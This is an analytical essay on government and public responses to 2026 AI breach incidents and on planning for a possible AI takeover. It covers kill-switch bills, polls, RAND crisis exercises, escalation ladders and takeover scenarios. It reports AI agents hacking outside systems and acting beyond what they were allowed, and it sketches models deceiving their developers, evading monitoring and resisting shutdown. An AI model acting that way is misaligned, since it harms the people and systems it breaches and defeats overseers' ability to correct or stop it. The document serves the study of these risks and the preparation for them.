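In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and said that the race to build self-improving AI was "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed on 9 September. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch'* (2026) quotes him as saying there is a more than 10 per cent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

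AI executives went further in 2026 than in 2023, when several signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. By mid-September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI had called for slower development of the most advanced AI. Leading AI companies warned the UN Security Council about the risks to humanity on 24 September, the day Australia announced the Medicare breach (Jose and Thomas, 2026, *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*).

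A company that calls its product dangerous also advertises the product's power. In a September poll, about half of Americans thought the executives believed their own warnings, while 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. Coxon's resignation is harder to dismiss as marketing, because Coxon gave up a job.

Hubinger was replying to a post about Coxon's warning, as one might expect from Kuran's theory of preference falsification. But this is weak evidence that people were revealing hidden opinions, because heads of AI companies had said similar things for years. Better evidence of hidden concern appeared on 29 September, when the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

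### The AI Kill Switch Act

Two days after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require developers to keep the ability to stop their models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it.

The bill applies only to commercial AI systems that were trained with computing worth more than 100 million dollars at American cloud prices and that earned their operator at least 500 million dollars in the previous year. According to Anadolu Agency, the events that could lead to an order include unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or 100 million dollars of damage. Other events require no harm, for example if an AI system sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from monitoring, changes its own safety restrictions or gains unauthorised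 access to its weights, the numbers that make up the model.

The department would have to match its order to the danger. It could first order a company to limit access to the system, cut its computing power or disable one capability, and then order a full shutdown if necessary. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and later go to court, but the order would stay in force during the challenge. Defying it could cost 20 million dollars a day. At that rate, a company that earns 500 million a year would owe a year's earnings in 25 days. For OpenAI, a full year of fines would come to 7.3 billion, or about 0.5 per cent of the 1.4 trillion valuation at which it was reportedly raising money in September.

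The bill sets its triggers in advance, as Neustadt and Fineberg had recommended for swine flu, but the Hugging Face breach that prompted it might not have met them. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and that the bill covers systems offered to outside customers. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The Medicare breach also began in an internal evaluation.

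A good reason for the exclusion is that developers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, and a law that treated every such result as an emergency would discourage them from looking for it. A lawyer could argue that an agent is no longer being tested once it runs code on another company's servers. But companies usually have their most capable models for some time before selling access to them, so a bill that leaves out that period misses some of the places where a loss of control is most likely to begin.

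The bill would also require companies to report covered incidents within 15 days of learning about them. If this had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 26 August, about two weeks earlier than it did. The rule would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. The bill would also do little against a system that had already copied itself to other people's computers, because the developer has to carry out the shutdown.

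In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted a vote before the Congress ended on 3 January. The bill expires if it has not passed by then, but Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, could reintroduce it.

### Why Congress did not act before the election

In Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan wanted large developers to publish safety frameworks, while Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the Energy Department to test advanced AI. The Senate majority leader was working on another bill with Amy Klobuchar. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that none of these proposals had enough support to move forward.

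The leaders who controlled the agenda opposed regulation. President Trump called warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said companies could police themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its lead over China.

On 16 September, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, tried to pass a bill requiring an AI kill switch that companies would control themselves. *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that he planned to ask for unanimous consent, which any one senator can refuse, because any other AI bill seemed impossible before the election. Rand Paul, another Republican, refused, according to *AI kill switch bill is dead* (Mark, 2026), and the House left for a seven-week recess. In Kingdon's terms, the problem was recognised, but supporters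 had not settled on one solution and the politics were unfavourable.

The government could act quickly when it wanted to. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The order restricted access only for foreign nationals. But Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Officials had in effect shut off two leading models a month before anyone introduced a bill to give them that power. The department lifted the controls later in June.

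### The White House accord

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The heads of Microsoft and several other companies attended the meeting but did not sign. Trump called the one-page document "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and makes sure they do not hack into systems unintentionally. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and a committee of the board receives the reports.

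The outside audit would be the most valuable of the four layers if it were rigorous. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the document does not create a common auditor or specify a testing method, so companies could choose auditors and tests that suit them. None of the layers requires companies to tell the government or the victim about a breach, which had been Albanese's main complaint five days earlier.

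Amodei called the accord "a start", and the president's AI adviser, David Sacks, said that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. The accord mentions possible future laws. Trump also signed a binding executive order that day, which required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

### Britain, Australia and other governments

The British government rejected a proposal by Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, to add an AI shutdown power to a cybersecurity bill. On 11 September it replied that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. This is a fair objection to relying on a national kill switch against a model that runs abroad, but a weaker one to a power to isolate a British data centre or cut off a service causing harm in Britain.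 The government said it was still exploring targeted measures.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham gave the AI safety minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the cabinet table. In October Narayan said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a breach like Australia's, and promised better cyber defences, preparation for serious incidents and work on how to report them. Two pilot schemes had already used AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies technology policy, objects in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. Any duty to report incidents might fall only on the organisations that an AI system attacks.

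Australia was the only one of these countries whose government had just been breached. It set up a taskforce to investigate the breach, review other cyber incidents involving AI, and consider whether OpenAI had committed a crime and whether the law needed changing. Maurice Chiodo of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk suggested enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion before writing new ones. That would be faster, but such laws usually depend on intent, and OpenAI said its models had taken actions it did not intend.

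The European Union and China had some relevant rules before the summer's breaches, so those rules were not a response to them. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Since January 2026, China's cybersecurity law has called for closer monitoring of AI risks. In the American debate, China came up mainly as a rival, and politicians cited it as a reason not to slow down.

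### What the polls asked

Three polls published within about a month of one another seem to differ on how many Americans fear extinction. Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a Politico poll in which 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes a poll for ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos in which 33 per cent saw a high risk.

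| Poll | Date in 2026 | What it asked about | Headline result | Share giving the strongest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politico | 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI destroys humanity | 63% at least moderate | 37% significant or almost certain |
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned | 38% very concerned |
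| ABC/Post/Ipsos | October | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high risk | 33% high risk |

Most of the disagreement between the polls comes from their wording. Someone who thinks there is a 2 per cent chance of extinction can reasonably be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten survival, but would probably not call the risk high. The share of respondents who chose the strongest answers was 37, 38 and 33 per cent in the three polls. The close match is partly luck, because the questions still differ, but "about a third of Americans are seriously worried" is a better summary than any of the headlines.

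Support for stopping AI development also depends on how the question is worded. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing development and continuing it, 48 per cent chose a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, while 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Many people who choose a pause when the only alternative is to continue would probably accept a slowdown instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Most thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China, which would be hard to do while slowing down.

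People had bigger worries about AI than extinction. In the ABC poll, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65 per cent a high risk to jobs, and 62 per cent a high risk that people would lose the ability to make decisions without AI. The last is close to passive loss of control, though respondents may have been thinking of students using AI for homework. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52 per cent were more worried about people using AI to do harm, and 33 per cent were more worried about AI agents doing harm on their own.

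### Did the incidents change anyone's mind?

Public opinion of AI was already negative before July and changed little afterwards. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 65 per cent of Americans in February and March, and 68 per cent in June and July, thought there was too little regulation of AI. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which the share who thought AI was bad for society rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September. Each survey had about 1,300 respondents, so chance alone could produce a change of nearly 4 points. Quinnipiac also found little change since March in whether people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

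Earlier polls about extinction worded the question differently, so differences between their results and Politico's 63 per cent reflect the wording as much as any change in opinion. In an older survey reported by Android Central, 53 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity. In a poll of 3,008 voters from just before the incidents, 27 per cent thought extinction likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

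Jain's poll is more useful as evidence of voters' priorities. Only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues, so nearly everyone who expected extinction ranked at least two other problems above it. This might be because people tend to act on dangers they have experienced, as Weber's experiments suggest. Some respondents may also have agreed with a dramatic statement without thinking about it much.

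Politicians may have affected opinion too. The ABC poll was conducted after Trump had called the danger a hoax. In it, 40 per cent of Democrats and 24 per cent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, although earlier experiments had found conservatives more worried about AI than liberals. The gap was smaller in Politico's poll, conducted on the same days as some of Trump's posts, with 70 per cent of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60 per cent of Trump's seeing at least a moderate risk. This looks like the start of a partisan split like the one among Americans over COVID-19, but the two polls' questions differ too much to prove it.

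### Data centres and the November election

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress, and some campaigners called it the "AI election". The best evidence for this is an NBC exit poll. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23 per cent of voters in the poll called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a major factor. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes the same question as covering AI and data centres together. Under either description, the poll does not measure how many people voted out of concern about AI escaping human control.

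Voters could also call as many issues crucial as they liked, and the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked above AI. CBS News (2026) described the election as a referendum on Trump and reported that voters who thought the economy was bad backed the Democrats. A party that gains that many seats for ordinary economic reasons would probably have won even if AI had not been an issue.

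Data centres did matter in particular places. They are noisy and use a lot of electricity and water, so local residents can notice them without an expert's help. In the NBC poll, 76 per cent opposed having one built in their community. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. The Republican governor of Texas had announced a halt to new permits before losing, which suggests that politicians felt pressure well before the election. Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that groups favouring faster AI development spent heavily but struggled to win races.

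It is unclear how much of the opposition to data centres is opposition to AI. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats opposition to data centres and fear of extinction as separate kinds of hostility. Earlier CBS News polling pointed to worries about the environment and resources, but CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that people who expect AI to do more harm than good also tend to oppose data centres nearby. People who are worried about AI in general have few ways to act on it, and voting against a local data centre is one of them.

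Blocking data centres is a poorly targeted response to loss of control, because a company can build elsewhere and the dangerous model may run in a data centre that already exists. But it could slow development somewhat if enough places did it. Asteroid defence also got much of its money from people who had other goals.

### What became binding

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main aim |
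|---|---|---|
| Export controls on two Anthropic models | Binding in June, for less than a month | Stop foreigners using the models for cyberattacks |
| AI Kill Switch Act | In a House committee | Keep AI systems under control |
| Kennedy's kill-switch bill | Blocked in the Senate | Keep AI systems under control |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Company controls and audits |
| British shutdown power | Refused by the government | Stop an AI system in an emergency |
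| British incident reporting | Under consideration | Learn about incidents and near misses |
| Australian taskforce | At work, with no new law yet | Investigate the breach and review the law |
| Local measures against data centres | Voters approved more than 40 | Restrict construction |
| American rule on renting chips | Binding since November | Limit China's access to computing power |
| American energy permitting bill | Passed by Congress on 1 December | Speed up energy projects |

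None of the binding American measures after July deals directly with AI systems acting on their own. The chip rule closed a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The permitting bill may even speed up AI development, since its opponents expect it to accelerate data centre construction, according to Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026). Several states have begun passing their own AI laws. The figure of 40 local votes comes from Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

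Pressure for federal action was still growing in December. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists safety standards, independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and kill switches among the leading proposals for the new Congress, but reports no consensus on which of them a law would include. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. A new group, Irreplaceable, has begun a campaign, modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, to halt development of the most advanced AI.

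Trump could veto any of this. Before the election, he promised to become "Mr. Veto" if the Democrats won (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so they would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. That is a lot, but AI is one of the few subjects on which the two parties regularly propose bills together.

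### Which predictions did well

Kingdon's theory has best explained the response so far, since alarm without an agreed solution or political support produced speeches and a voluntary pledge. Carlsmith was right that visible failures would lead to attempts at correction and that competition would hinder them. OpenAI tightened its testing, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the Medicare case shows that a company can be correcting itself while the victim is still unaware of the incident.

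Much as after Chernobyl, the most consistent demand in Washington, London and Canberra in 2026 was for incident reporting. The response was slower than in 1986, when governments concluded a treaty in less than five months. Almost five months after the Hugging Face disclosure, American developers still had no general federal duty to report such a breach.

Yudkowsky and Soares expected people to dismiss warning signs, and the evidence here is mixed. The polls don't suggest that the public dismissed the incidents, and Lieu and Moran produced a bill in only two days. But the incidents added little to existing concern, and no government limited how capable AI may become. Bills have stalled for a few months, which is too short a time to refute Barnett's longer-term forecast of stricter rules.

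Krueger's prediction has hardly been tested in the United States, because it concerns leaders who accept that AI threatens them, and Trump did not. Britain is a better test. Burnham acknowledged risks to national security and Narayan told companies not to release systems they cannot control, yet their government refused a shutdown power and imposed no new obligations on developers. If leaders who accept the danger keep responding this way, Krueger's theory will be hard to defend.

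## Predicting the response to an AI takeover attempt: exercises, plans and forecasts

The incidents of 2026 showed how people respond to a warning shot, but no AI system has yet attempted a takeover. To predict how governments would respond to one, researchers have run exercises based on imaginary crises, adapted plans from other emergencies and estimated how likely each step is to succeed. These methods show what a government lacks more reliably than they predict what it would do.

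### The Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four crisis exercises that RAND began running in spring 2025. In each, 11 to 14 people spent two hours playing the senior officials who advise the American president in a security crisis. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. Everyone in the fourth exercise had worked in government, but only one of the 12 people in the third had.

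The participants first heard about a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, other countries were reporting similar attacks, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, a briefing confirmed that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computers worldwide and taking over factories, and they had not communicated with anyone.

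During the first turn, every group argued about who had done it, because each suspect called for a different response.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured | Part played by China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Useful partner |
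| A rogue AI system | Lock down networks quickly to stop it spreading | Essential partner |

A president who had just mobilised forces against China could hardly ask it for help locking down networks in the same week. Participants therefore looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of vital infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might control. But uncertainty about further attacks pushed them towards more aggressive measures, and in a real crisis officials would probably feel the most pressure to strike in the days when they knew least about who the attacker was.

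### What the participants asked for

All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines and disconnect vital infrastructure, but they did not know which systems to choose or whether the government could do it. They resorted to the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They also wanted to know how much harm their own emergency measures would cause. Private companies run most of the systems involved and might have imported many of the robots, so the US government would need help from domestic and foreign firms.

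Every group wanted to set up a back channel to China before any crisis, and to have backups for services such as finance, food and health care. Every group also wanted to attack the AI agents, with ideas ranging from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. But some participants in each exercise thought the country would need its own AI to defend itself. These aims conflict because a government that disables data centres may lose its defensive AI along with the hostile system.

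Only one group pointed out that the AI agents had probably compromised the communications everyone would use to coordinate. Two groups discussed the public. They feared panic, as officials often do, and could not agree whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines or leave them alone in case responders needed them.

### What a two-hour exercise can show

In RAND's account of the exercises, Girven says the aim of the series is "not prediction but preparedness", and the short format suits that aim. When groups with different backgrounds all ask for the same missing list or the same line of communication to Beijing, the gap is probably real. The exercises also show which options interfere with each other, which is hard to see in a plan that covers one threat at a time.

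The exercises are much weaker evidence of what a president would choose. Smith and colleagues report common themes but no votes, so readers cannot tell how many participants would have backed a strike on China. The organisers invited many people because they worked on AI or had shown an interest in it, so these participants may have been quicker than other officials to believe that an AI had gone rogue. Nobody's career or family was at risk. Participants also did not have to do the hardest work, which is discovering the attack and identifying who is behind it, because they learned both from briefings.

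RAND has since run ten games about an AI-generated virus, with 119 participants, which Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* draws on another 26 games. Repeating a game makes it less likely that a finding came from one unusual group, but it cannot correct for assumptions in a script that every group shares.

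RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games in which China exploits American anger about AI and job losses, then attacks AI infrastructure. Players in these games also struggled to work out who was responsible in time to choose a response. State and local officials might have to act first, without clear communication with the federal government.

Other exercises have lasted longer. HS Today's *CISA, JCDC, Government and Industry Partners Conduct AI Tabletop Exercise* reports that the first American federal exercise on AI security incidents, in June 2024, brought together more than 50 experts for four hours. In 2025, Canada's Privy Council Office co-hosted a full day of scenarios that led to CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*. Players in a longer exercise have more time to reconsider their decisions, though they still know that nobody will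 die as a result of them.

AI company executives are also preparing for the political revolt that might follow a cyberattack on banks, the internet or power supplies, according to Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), a repost of an Axios report. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to 12 months, although OpenAI said it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable. "Major event" is so vague that almost any serious cyberattack could seem to confirm the forecast.

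The companies' planners expect Democrats in Congress to try to shut AI down but to struggle, because the economy depends on AI investment and anyone can already download capable models. A Democratic aide was more hopeful, pointing out that the parties had cooperated over COVID-19 and the 2008 financial crisis. But in both crises Congress mostly agreed to spend money, which is easier than agreeing to close an industry.

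### Writing the plan before the crisis

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) borrowed ideas from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning. It proposed a federal unit for AI emergencies, auditors based inside AI companies, regular drills, triggers that officials agree on in advance, and a hotline staffed by people able to understand what callers report. Somani and colleagues recommended that developers practise passing warnings upwards and that governments protect employees who report a danger.

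Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, recommends drafting agreements in advance so that leaders do not have to negotiate from scratch in a crisis. The IAEA's voluntary guidelines served much the same purpose after Chernobyl. The Future Society, which works on AI policy, points out that no US federal plan covers what to do when an AI system becomes dangerously capable.

An agreed trigger also needs an agreed definition. The computer scientist Stuart Russell described the Hugging Face breach as a significant loss of control, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, would probably call it a "deviation", an event that does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. They use "bounded" loss of control for events that do great damage and are hard to contain, and "strict" loss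 of control for outcomes as severe and permanent as human extinction. They worry that without such distinctions people will exaggerate minor events and make the real danger seem far-fetched.

### Circuit-breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher argues that accidents and hostile systems need different plans. In an accident, AI systems might react to one another faster than people can follow, but disconnecting them stops the problem. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically after a steep fall, and nuclear reactors shut down when they exceed a safety limit. Gruetzemacher wants similar circuit-breakers for AI that would work without human approval and be easy to reset.

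For a hostile AI system, which would resist efforts to stop it, Gruetzemacher borrows the idea of an escalation ladder from nuclear strategy. Increasingly senior officials would authorise increasingly severe measures, keeping each in place until investigators confirmed the threat was gone.

| Severity | Accident: circuit-breakers | Hostile system: escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Class 0 | Automatic switches stop systems within one organisation | Staff monitor the system closely and isolate it |
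| Class 1 | Regulators shut systems down across a country | Governments cut networks and computing power |
| Class 2 | Several countries shut systems down together | Governments cut power and production despite catastrophic side effects |

An automatic circuit-breaker trips at a limit that officials set long before the emergency. Deciding in advance saves time but risks false alarms. A false alarm could kill people if it cut off a country's power, whereas halting one data centre needlessly would only be a nuisance. Gruetzemacher therefore thinks that automatic triggers are generally unsuitable for Class 2 measures, and that these should require very strong evidence and approval from the highest political level. Gruetzemacher accepts that such evidence may not arrive quickly.

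Gruetzemacher suggests taking a measure once the damage from the incident is about as large as the damage the measure would do. Officials who are unsure whether the threat is real need to adjust this rule. Suppose a network shutdown costs 200 billion dollars, an unchecked AI system would do 2 trillion dollars of damage, and the shutdown has a 50 per cent chance of preventing it. If the threat is real, the shutdown prevents 1 trillion dollars of damage on average. It is therefore worth ordering if the chance that the threat is real exceeds 20 per cent (200 billion ÷ 1 trillion).

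These figures are invented, but they show why Gruetzemacher wants governments to invest in backup supplies of food, medicine and power. If backups halved the harm from a shutdown, officials could justify it at a 10 per cent chance. The calculation is less useful for a permanent takeover, because if officials treat the loss as practically unlimited, almost any suspicion justifies a shutdown, as under the one percent doctrine.

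Gruetzemacher's plan also depends on knowing whether an incident is an accident or an attack, the kind of question that delayed participants in RAND's exercises. Gruetzemacher doesn't explain how to detect and verify an incident, and says little about how countries would coordinate. A reasonable first step would be to respond to both accidents and attacks with a reversible circuit-breaker that causes little disruption, and to investigate while it is in place.

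### China's four phases

In February 2025, China added AI security incidents to its National Emergency Response Plan, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. The Strategist, an Australian security publication, calls China the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level. Chinese law divides emergency response into four phases, and Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) propose measures for each in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

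| Phase | Examples of measures for AI |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Developers commit in advance to safeguards that apply once a model reaches a dangerous level of ability |
| Monitoring and early warning | Developers test models regularly, and data centre operators look for AI systems copying themselves |
| Response and rescue | Companies restrict or suspend the model and report the incident |
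| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigators look for causes without assigning blame, and staff rehearse past incidents |

In September 2025, a Chinese standards committee issued emergency guidelines for generative AI that use the same phases and four severity levels. Officials know these phases from natural disasters and epidemics, so they would not have to invent a procedure during an AI crisis. However, the guidelines are not binding, and China's AI rules mostly address prohibited content and ordinary security problems. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations.

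An established system does not guarantee early action either, as China already had one when COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan. In early 2026, Chinese regulators moved quickly to restrict an AI agent called OpenClaw at state-owned companies and government agencies over data security concerns. But restricting one new program causes little disruption, so this is weak evidence of whether they would shut down AI that the economy depended on.

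Western rules focus on reporting. California requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York will require safety incidents to be reported within 72 hours from January 2027. The EU's code of practice sets a two-day deadline for reporting incidents that seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure.

### What carries over from ordinary emergencies

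Trained roles, rehearsed plans and a clear chain of command help firefighters and ambulance crews act quickly, and would help in an AI emergency too. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. Staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026, and within an hour they had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. This was an easy case, because the institute was running the test and knew which machines to disconnect.

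Unlike a fire, a hostile AI system might adapt to the defenders' plans, so rehearsing a single response many times could make the defenders predictable. Planners can reduce this problem by rehearsing several responses and keeping some details secret. People who know their roles should also find it easier to switch to a new plan.

Shutting down networks or power to contain an AI system would also be far more disruptive than turning off the gas to a burning house, which inconveniences only a few people. It would interrupt hospitals, payments and food deliveries, and perhaps the responders' own communications. The harm would grow every day, and officials would struggle to decide when to end the shutdown, because they could not check for surviving copies of the system the way firefighters check for heat and smoke.

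Emergency services practise regularly and can call on neighbouring towns for help. Nobody has practised responding to a real rogue AI, and if many countries were attacked at once, few could help the others. Responders would also depend on experts at AI companies, including the company whose product had caused the emergency.

### Limiting emergency powers beforehand

An official who can shut down networks to stop an AI system can also misuse that power. American states wrote many of their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but often define a disaster broadly enough to include one caused by AI. A governor who declares an emergency may be able to suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property. In October 2026 a writer for the Cato Institute argued that legislatures should limit these powers before an AI emergency, because with COVID-19 they did so only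 after governors had used them.

The article proposes requiring governors to have objective evidence before declaring an AI emergency, such as a finding by technical experts independent of the company involved. A declaration would lapse after a short period, perhaps 14 days, unless the legislature approved it, and each renewal would need new evidence and another vote. Legislators would also list the powers available in an AI emergency and exclude the most sweeping ones. The author points out that a governor could still act in the first hours despite these limits.

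The time limit is the most convincing part, because two weeks is long enough to contain many incidents and the vote would force officials to explain why a longer emergency was necessary. But the requirement for independent evidence could prevent a governor from acting in the first hours, because outside experts might need days to get and understand a company's records. A better rule might allow brief, reversible measures on weak evidence and require an independent finding to extend them.

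Excluding powers in advance is risky for the same reason that banning particular COVID-19 measures is. The article would rule out seizing private property, but a government might need to seize a data centre whose owner refused to switch it off. The AI Kill Switch Act avoids some of this problem by giving a federal department one specific power. Legislators also need a way to vote if the attack has damaged communications, or a declaration could lapse when it was most needed.

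### Three ways a takeover could happen

Who would have to act, and on what evidence, depends on how the AI system gains power.

| | Open attack | Concealed bid for power | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | Visible damage | Strange test results or records inside a company | A trend over several years |
| First people to decide | National leaders | Company executives | Managers and officials in thousands of organisations |
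| Main question | Who did it? | Is the system deceiving its developers? | Do people still make the important decisions? |
| Cost of acting | Lost infrastructure | A delayed product and perhaps a lost lead | Lost savings and convenience |
| Likely mobilisation | Fast and large, perhaps against the wrong enemy | Small until someone has strong evidence | Slow and uneven |

The reaction to terrorism suggests that an open attack would produce the biggest response, but governments might direct that response at a rival state. Even if they correctly identified the AI system as the attacker, it might already have spread too far for their measures to work.

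Wasil and colleagues describe a concealed bid for power at an imaginary AI company. A new model makes research ten times faster, and tests suggest that it may soon be able to deceive its overseers. It appears helpful, but the staff could not tell if it were lying. Executives keep using it because they fear that a less careful competitor will overtake them. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom to tell. As in the threshold models, several might speak up if a few colleagues did so first, but all stay silent. The public would know nothing, so it could not put pressure on anyone.

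When people lose control to AI gradually, there may be nothing hidden to uncover. Benjamin Boudreaux, a RAND researcher interviewed in *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (RAND, 2026), describes three ways people can lose the ability to decide. Organisations can automate people out of a decision, give AI systems what amounts to a vote, or let AI choose the options that people see. The last is the hardest to notice. If an AI system reduces ten possible policies to two, a committee still votes, but its members may never hear of the other eight.

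Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon modelled this by counting the people and AI systems in the groups that can settle a decision. For example, once three members of a five-member committee that decides by majority are AI systems, they can outvote the people. Reversing the change would then be difficult, because the AI systems would have to give up their power, people might have lost the necessary skills, and removing AI from so many organisations would be expensive.

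Even without a single alarming event, narrower problems such as job losses or a bad automated decision could lead to rules that slow an AI takeover. This could happen without people ever agreeing that one was happening.

### Multiplying the four links

A response succeeds only if all four of its steps succeed, from noticing the danger to carrying out a measure that works in time. *Evaluating the Reliability of Emergency Response Systems for Large-Scale Incident Operations* (Jackson, Faith and Willis, 2010) studies emergency services with the methods engineers use to study how a system's reliability depends on its parts.

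If each of the four links has a 0.3 chance of holding, the response has about a 0.008 chance of succeeding (0.3⁴), compared with about 0.66 (0.9⁴) if each link has a 0.9 chance. An analyst who knows only that each link's chance is between 0.3 and 0.9 therefore cannot tell whether the response would almost certainly fail or probably succeed.

The next table gives different figures for the three scenarios. All are illustrative guesses, and each is conditional on the earlier links having held.

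| Link | Open attack | Concealed bid for power | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Enough people believe that AI is the danger | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Someone decides on a measure | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The measure works in time | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| All four | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

The step in the response most likely to fail differs between scenarios. After an open attack, it is getting the chosen measure to work. A concealed bid for power is hard to notice or believe in, but people who discover it early have a better chance of stopping it. If control is lost gradually, many people may see the trend, but none may be willing to make the sacrifices needed to reverse it.

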